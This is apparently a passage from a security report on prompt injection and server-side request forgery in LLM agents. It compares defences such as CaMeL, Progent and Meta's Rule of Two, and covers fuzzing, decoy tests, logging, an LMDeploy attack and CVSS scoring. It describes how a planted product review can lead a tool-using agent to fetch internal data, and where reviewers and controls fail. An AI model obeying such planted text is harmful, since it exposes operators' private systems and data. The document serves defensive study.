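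The dual LLM design is more flexible. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and stores its answer in a variable. The privileged model refers to the variable by name without seeing its contents.

In the code-then-execute design, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models. CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, uses this design and also tracks where each value came from as the program runs. Before a tool call, it can check that record against a policy. When the customer asks for the manual, CaMeL can detect that the address came from a review and block the web request, which a fixed plan alone can't do. The operator has to write the policy, and a policy that accepts addresses from reviews still allows the attack.

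The sixth design, context minimisation, removes the user's message from the context after the model has acted on it, so the message can't influence how the model presents the results. The other designs mostly don't protect against the user. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so an attacker in a public chat can ask for the staff directory, and the privileged model may write a program that fetches it.

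Beurer-Kellner and colleagues regard planted text as a low risk for their furniture shop's chatbot because they assume it doesn't retrieve product reviews. They treat summarizing reviews as a separate case, in which the model has no tools. The kitchen shop's agent both reads reviews and has tools, which makes it harder to protect than either of their examples.

### What the separation costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL. Its automated attacker used a strong model to revise each planted instruction up to six times, and the only feedback was whether earlier versions had worked. The table also includes Progent, which restricts tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request and can update that policy as the agent works. The figures are percentages of 57 ordinary tasks run without an attack and of 389 attack cases.

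| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, Progent | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Attacks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 63.2 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 73.7 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 57.9 | 34.7 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89.5 | 38.6 | 78.9 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2 | 40.4 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

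CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but also prevented the agent from finishing much of its work. Completion rates fell most in tasks based on the office chat program Slack, several of which involve reading web pages. CaMeL stopped every attack in the Slack tasks, but the models completed only 19 to 43 per cent of them, compared with 76 to 95 per cent without a defence.

With Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL reduced the number of successful attacks from seven to two and the number of completed tasks from 40 to 23. The argument for CaMeL is that it doesn't depend on the model's resistance to planted text, though an operator looking only at these averages might reasonably decide against using it.

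All five models are small or fast. Writing a correct program without seeing the data is hard, so stronger models might lose fewer tasks. The tool descriptions also matter. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, explains that CaMeL needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can work it out from the result. Its researchers had to add these formats to two benchmarks to get reasonable performance, which they consider a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a shop with three tools but less so for an agent that opens arbitrary web pages.

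CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters and prompts, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a competing defence. A customer waiting in a chat window would notice the delay more than someone who leaves an agent to work overnight.

Progent did badly on a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, although it looks like a better compromise in the table. Task completion fell from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7 to 1.7 per cent with Gemini. With Progent, neither model completed any shopping tasks.

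Another defence, ROPE, resembles the rule about the origin of addresses. It accepts a sensitive value in a tool call only if the value can be traced to the user. On the open-ended tasks with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut successful attacks from 59.1 to 2.9 per cent, while task completion fell only from 46.7 to 43.3 per cent. This suggests that checking where values came from can reduce task completion much less than moving the whole task into a program does. But several of the *AutoDojo* researchers also developed ROPE, so this result needs independent confirmation more than the CaMeL figures do.

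The first benchmark, AgentDojo, has a known fault. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the planted text replaces a bill that the agent needs, so the agent cannot complete the task under any defence. This distorts completion rates measured during attacks, but it does not affect the figures in the table, which come from runs without attacks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a simpler test. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

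The rule is easy to misapply to SSRF. The second property has to cover everything the network lets the agent reach, including services that nobody meant it to use. The kitchen shop's developers know that their agent reads reviews and sends web requests, but they would probably say that it has no access to sensitive systems, because they built it to open product pages. Its request tool can also reach the staff directory.

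In a public chat, the user's messages are untrustworthy input and the agent's answers go to outsiders. A public support agent therefore always has the first and third properties, so the rule does not allow it general access to internal systems.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling every combination of two properties "Safe". This is too generous, because an agent without private data can still follow a planted instruction to post an attacker's text or place a false order. Evoke Security (2025) calls the rule a step in the right direction but uses Meta's own example of an e-mail agent to argue that its logic is faulty. It also quotes Meta's warning that the rule is not "a finish line". The rule helps developers spot a dangerous combination early, but it doesn't give them a reliable way to remove a property.

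### The controls applied to the support agent

The table applies each control to the planted kettle review and the staff directory on the same server. "Breaks" means the control stops the attack at that step if the operator has set it up correctly.

| Control | 1. Instruction enters | 2. Model issues call | 3. Request reaches service | 4. Data returns | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall at the network's edge | No effect | No effect | No effect on loopback | Can block requests to the attacker's server | The chat window stays open |
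| Request tool on a separate machine, behind a proxy | No effect | No effect | Breaks | Can block unlisted servers | Permitted services that fetch addresses |
| Login on every directory route | No effect | No effect | Breaks, because the directory refuses the caller | No effect | Tools that hold valid credentials |
| Required header or token | No effect | No effect | Breaks for tools that can't supply it | No effect | Tools that set headers or run commands |
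| No state changes by GET | No effect | No effect | Stops deletions but not reads | No effect | Tools that can send other kinds of request |
| Rule on the origin of addresses | No effect | No effect | Breaks, because the application refuses the call | Limits requests to the attacker's server | An attacker who types the address |
| Map-reduce on reviews | Breaks for the model that has tools | No effect | No effect | No effect | Other sources of planted text |
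| CaMeL | Breaks for the model that has tools | Breaks for calls outside the program | Can refuse an address from a review | Can refuse to send data out | An attacker in the chat, or a loose policy |
| Rule of Two | Breaks if the agent reads no untrusted text | No effect | Breaks if the agent has no internal access | Breaks if the agent can't communicate externally | Access that the developers overlooked |

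For this shop, the obvious choices are to run the request tool on a separate machine and require a login for the directory. The agent has no reason to read the directory, so it loses nothing, and both controls also work against an attacker who types the directory's address into the chat. CaMeL would take more work and protect less against that attacker.

### Agents that need internal access

Blocking internal addresses would make some agents useless. An engineer's agent, for example, may need server logs, a company wiki and a page that shows which services are running. Logs also contain text from strangers, so the agent reads any instructions planted there in the same context and with the same permissions it uses for confidential data.

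The general request tool is usually the first thing to remove. The engineer's agent can instead have one tool that reads logs and another that searches the wiki, each with a fixed destination and read-only credentials. In the kitchen shop's order lookup, the model doesn't even need to supply a customer number, because the application can add the logged-in customer's number itself. A planted instruction then can't make the tool look up another customer.

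An agent that combines public and internal information is harder to restrict. Suppose the shop's buyer wants to compare internal sales figures with competitors' prices. One component could open the competitors' pages and return only product numbers and prices. Another, without web access, could read the sales figures and write the comparison. This works well for numbers, but if the buyer also wants to know why customers prefer a competitor's kettle, the answer is free text, which can contain instructions.

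Lan and colleagues suggest tracking the influence of untrusted text through the agent and putting a warning label on any parameter that text affects. The application could then block the request, ask the user or record the event. In an ordinary agent, though, every output depends on the whole context, so once the agent has read one web page, a strict tracker would label all its later calls. CaMeL avoids this by tracking separate values in a program, which is part of why it takes a lot of resources to run.

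Human approval is the usual fallback, but people approve too many requests. Willison describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. According to Anthropic, auto mode, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands. Lan and colleagues add that web requests are hard to review because a user often can't judge whether a "connectivity check" is genuine.

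Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions, and none of the 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package before running the tests. This looks like ordinary work, and he doubts that any automatic reviewer could reliably catch it.

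Willison therefore prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For a programmer's agent that has to open pages on the loopback address, this could mean a container that holds only the site under development and a database of invented customers. The agent can then use every service in the container, and a forged request can't reach the programmer's other services. If the agent needs cloud credentials, he recommends using credentials for a non-production account with a strict spending limit.

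## Finding the flaw in code and in logs

Ordinary use of PraisonAI's search tool did not reveal the exposed server address. Developers can find such a flaw before release by tracing where the model's output goes in the code and by testing whether each tool will connect to a harmless internal service. They will still miss some flaws, so operators also need logs that show when an agent contacts an address it has no reason to use.

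### Tracing model output to a request

Data-flow analysis follows a value through a program from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, a function where that data can cause harm. For SSRF, the sinks are the functions that send web requests. A path from source to sink without an adequate check is a taint-style vulnerability. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) notes that language models may become a new source of untrusted input for sinks that software already had. A developer should therefore treat a tool call's parameters like text a stranger typed into a form.

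Automated tracing is harder in agents than in most programs. A framework usually selects a tool by name at runtime, so no line of code directly connects the model's reply to the function that sends the request. A developer can work around this by treating every parameter of every function offered to the model as a source of untrusted input.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, start from the sinks and work backwards. Their program, AgentFuzz, is a fuzzer, which tests software by trying many inputs and altering the promising ones. It does the following for each place where an agent's code calls a dangerous function:

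1. It traces the callers of that function and collects the names of their classes and methods.
2. A language model infers from these names what the tool does and writes a prompt that should make the agent use it.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent with the prompt, records which code ran and scores the result.
4. It rewrites the best prompts, either to make the agent choose another tool or to satisfy a condition in the code.
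5. Once a prompt reaches a request function, AgentFuzz replaces the relevant part of the prompt with a loopback address and checks whether that address arrives at the function.

With the settings in the paper, the score in the third step is

F = 0.5M + 0.5/d − P

where M is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the code that ran matches the target's purpose, d is the distance to the sink in the program's control flow, and P is a penalty for prompts that AgentFuzz has already selected often. M can contribute up to 5 points and the distance normally no more than 0.5, so the model's rating does most of the steering.

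Liu and colleagues used AgentFuzz to test 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service, all running on GPT-4o. They examined 828 calls to dangerous functions and found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents. Ten of the flaws (29 per cent) were SSRF, spread over eight agents. On average, testing an agent took about 3.5 hours of processor time and cost at most $6.90 in model fees.

Exploiting 14 of the 24 other flaws required adding text that overrode the model's instructions. None of the SSRF flaws needed it, presumably because opening a web address looks like an ordinary task. However, the attacker in this study types directly to the agent, so the result doesn't show how often the same models would obey a planted review.

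LLMSmith, an older tool that traces code without running the agent, found 10 real flaws in the same agents and raised 332 false alarms. It looks only for functions that run code or commands, so it could not have found any of the SSRF flaws. The comparison shows how unreliable coarse tracing can be, but not how well it would find SSRF flaws if it also looked for functions that make web requests.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97 per cent of the flaws they knew about. They also reviewed 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had passed as safe, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all the calls it passed and found closer to 78 per cent of the total, though an estimate based on one case is very uncertain. In the case it missed, the agent stored the attacker's text and used it only in a later exchange. AgentFuzz tests one prompt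 at a time, so it can't find such delayed attacks. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) applies fuzzing to flaws that involve several tools in a workflow.

### Testing with a decoy service

A developer can test a request tool without touching any real internal service. The developer starts a small web service on the loopback address of a test machine, has it return a random marker string, and calls the tool with the service's address. A safe tool rejects the address without connecting to it.

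The test should record both whether the decoy received a request and whether the marker appeared in the tool's output. The test for PraisonAI's spider tools in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2902* (2026) does this.

| Decoy received a request | Marker in the output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The tool refused, provided that the test itself works |
| Yes | Yes | The tool can read internal services |
| Yes | No | The request was blind, or the tool discarded the reply |
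| No | Yes | The test is faulty, for example because of a stored reply from an earlier run |

Looking only for the marker can miss a request that the tool did send. In the test of PraisonAI's search tool that OSV reproduces, the marker appeared only because the decoy returned it in the one field the tool keeps. If the decoy had returned plain text, the marker would not have appeared, even though the tool would still have sent the request.

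A broken tool can also appear safe, so the developer should confirm that it can open a permitted page and that the decoy receives a request when the address check is off. To test the steps of the check, the developer can then give the tool a host name that resolves to the decoy, a host name whose address changes between lookups, and a URL that redirects to the decoy. The redirecting server is usually local too, so the developer has to make the check treat it as public. Otherwise the tool refuses the first address and never reaches the redirect.

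PraisonAI's developers fixed one tool after another, which suggests running the test on every tool automatically. A test program could put the decoy's address into each text parameter in turn, including those that nobody thinks of as addresses. This would have revealed the flaw in the search tool's server setting. The program should run in an isolated copy of the system, because some tools delete files or send messages.

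These tests call the tool directly, so the result doesn't depend on a model's behaviour. Testing the whole agent, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did with TicketOracle, also gives information about the model. But the agent may pass only because the model declined that particular prompt, even though the tool would still accept the address.

### What to log

After release, an operator needs enough information to reconstruct what led to a request. The table shows what the operator would learn from each record about the kettle review.

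| Record | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Text the agent read before the call, and where it came from | The review that contained the directory's address |
| Tool name and parameters | The address as the model wrote it |
| Numeric address the tool connected to | A loopback address, even if the host name looked public |
| Every redirect | Whether a public page sent the tool to the directory |
| Response status and size | Whether the directory returned a short error or the whole phone list |

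The log should include refused requests, since they show that somebody has planted instructions even when the address check works. The agent's answers can't replace the log, because they looked harmless in most of the successful attacks in Lan and colleagues' study.

*CVE-2026-33626* (2026), a report by the cloud security company Sysdig, recommends an alert for any request from a model server to a loopback, link-local or private address. According to Sysdig, such requests "should be zero in normal operation". An agent that does only public research should also make no such requests, because the sites it needs are on the public internet.

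Let q be the share of all requests that are forged requests to internal addresses, and b the share that are legitimate requests to internal addresses. The probability that an alert is genuine is

q / (q + b)

Suppose that 10 in every million requests are forged. If a research agent also follows one faulty link to a private address per million requests, 10 of 11 alerts are genuine (91 per cent). A programmer's agent might legitimately open a loopback page in one request out of five, or 200,000 per million, so only about 0.005 per cent of its alerts would be genuine. Its operator has to narrow the rule, for example to ports other than the one used by the site under development. An operator who runs SearXNG beside PraisonAI needs to exempt only SearXNG's address and port, not the whole machine.

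If the agent uses a proxy, the tool's log may show only the proxy's address, so the proxy has to record the final destination. The log also needs protection, because any complete responses it stores may contain the staff's phone numbers. Logging the size of each response instead is usually enough to trigger an alert. The log also contains the planted text, so an engineer shouldn't give it to an agent that has a request tool.

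### LMDeploy: an attack within 13 hours

LMDeploy is a toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory for running language models on a server. Some of these models accept images, and a user can send an image's web address instead of the file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail*, in versions before 0.12.3, the function that downloaded the image did not check whether the address was internal. The Hacker News (2026) credits Igor Stepansky of Orca Security with finding the flaw.

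Sysdig set up a honeypot, a vulnerable machine meant to attract attackers. GitHub published the advisory in its main database on 21 April 2026 at 15:04 UTC, and the first attack on the honeypot came 12 hours and 31 minutes later. An advisory had been on LMDeploy's project page since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig counts from the later date because advisories on project pages are hard to search for. That is a fair measure for operators who rely on the main database, but the attacker may have had longer to prepare.

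The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes. They tried the cloud metadata service first, then the default Redis database port on the loopback address. Next they tested whether the server could contact an outside machine, tried an administrative function that can disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster, and probed more loopback ports.

The attacker put each address in the image field, and the server fetched it without any decision by the model, as in LangChain's token counter. The attack therefore involved no prompt injection. The attacker also switched between two models, and Sysdig suggests this was because some models refuse suspicious inputs. That seems a weak explanation, since the server downloads the image before the model can process it.

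Sysdig found no public attack code at the time, but the advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig believes that language models help attackers turn such details into working attacks, though it has no evidence that this attacker used a model. The attack shows that an operator who installs updates once a month could be weeks too late, but because it hit a honeypot, it doesn't show that anyone broke into a real LMDeploy server.

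An alert on internal addresses would have caught the first request. Sysdig, which sells detection software, names seven ready-made rules for this kind of attack, but all seven concern metadata services, so they would have missed the requests to loopback ports.

### How severity scores differ

Operators often decide what to update first by CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10 that combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage results. PraisonAI's SSRF flaws scored between 5.5 and 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. Of the six scores in the table, three come from OSV, two from the security company PT Security (*PT-2026-61780*, 2026; *PT-2026-61769*, 2026), and one from Enginsight's vulnerability database (*CVE-2026-55525*).

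| PraisonAI flaw | Score | Attack route | Privileges | User interaction | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider tools, exact strings | 5.5 | Local | None | Required | Unchanged | OSV |
| Spider tools, redirects | 6.5 | Network | None | Required | Unchanged | PT Security |
| Crawl tool, redirects | 7.5 | Network | None | None | Unchanged | Enginsight |
| Crawl tool, no check | 7.7 | Network | Low | None | Changed | OSV |
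| Spider tools, unresolved names | 8.5 | Network | Low | None | Changed | PT Security |
| Search tool | 8.8 | Network | None | Required | Changed | OSV |

"Privileges" means the access an attacker needs beforehand, such as an ordinary account. "User interaction" means somebody other than the attacker has to do something. The scope is "changed" if the flaw harms a system beyond the control of the faulty component.

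The two redirect flaws are nearly the same mistake in neighbouring tools, and their ratings differ only in user interaction. For a flaw with unchanged scope that seriously exposes data but does no other damage, the score is

3.595 + 8.22 × V × K × R × U, rounded up to one decimal place

where V is 0.85 for a network attack, K is 0.77 for low complexity and R is 0.85 for no privileges. U is 0.62 if a user has to act and 0.85 if not. The results are 6.43 and 7.48, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

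Either assumption can be right for the same tool. In the kitchen shop, an attack through a review works only if a customer asks about the kettle, but an attacker can also type into the public chat without involving anyone else. The privileges an attacker needs also depend on the deployment. The crawl tool's score would rise from 7.7 to 8.6 if it were calculated for an attacker without an account.

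The lowest and highest ratings both assume an attacker with no privileges and a user who acts, so the gap between their scores comes from other factors. Changing the attack route from local to network raises the score from 5.5 to 6.5, and changing the scope from "unchanged" to "changed" raises it to 7.4. The search tool's rating also includes some damage to integrity and availability, which brings it to 8.8. The local rating seems too low for a tool that opens web pages, since an attacker can plant text on a page from anywhere. "Changed" is probably the better scope for SSRF, because the harm usually falls on the internal service.

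A flaw's severity score also depends on the CVSS version. Exploit Intel's *PraisonAIAgents has SSRF via unvalidated URL in `web_crawl` httpx fallback* gives CVE-2026-40160 a score of 6.5 under version 3, while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40160* (2026) gives it 7.1 under version 4.0.

CVSS 3.1 has no separate measure of how often a model follows planted text. The closest metric is attack complexity, which all six ratings in the table set to low. If a model's resistance to planted text justified setting it to high, the score for PraisonAI's search tool would fall from 8.8 to 7.5. LMDeploy also scores 7.5 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2607* (2026), but the attack on it did not depend on a model following planted text. An operator who ran both programs and went by the published scores would have updated PraisonAI first.

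### Framework or deployer

People disagree about whether SSRF in an agent is the fault of the framework or of whoever deployed it on a network full of unprotected services. OSV's advisory on the search tool blames the framework, because an attack needed only the default tools. The advisory on the spider tools accepts that they fetch arbitrary addresses and criticizes only their failed protection against internal ones. By that standard, the deployer would be responsible for SSRF in a tool that came with no promise of protection. But without reading PraisonAI's schema generator, a deployer could hardly have known that the model was able to set the search server's address.

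The deployer is arguably at fault because only the deployer knows which internal services exist, whether they require a login and which of them the agent needs. Sysdig advises LMDeploy's users to restrict outbound traffic and require authentication on internal databases. It also observes that companies often install model servers without the usual security review. However, LMDeploy's own administrative functions required no login by default, so the framework itself added an unprotected service to the network.

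The developer who builds an application on a framework also shares responsibility. Liu and colleagues found that agent developers tend to rely on instructions to the model even where a check in code would work. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* traces 221 vulnerabilities to 15 root causes in seven components, so it is unlikely that one party is always to blame.

PraisonAI's crawl tool divides responsibility sensibly. It is supposed to refuse internal addresses unless the operator turns on a setting for local crawling, so an operator who does that accepts the risk. According to Enginsight, redirects in CVE-2026-55525 reached internal services while the setting was off. The framework was clearly at fault, although a deployer who had moved the tool to a machine with no route to internal services would still have been safe.
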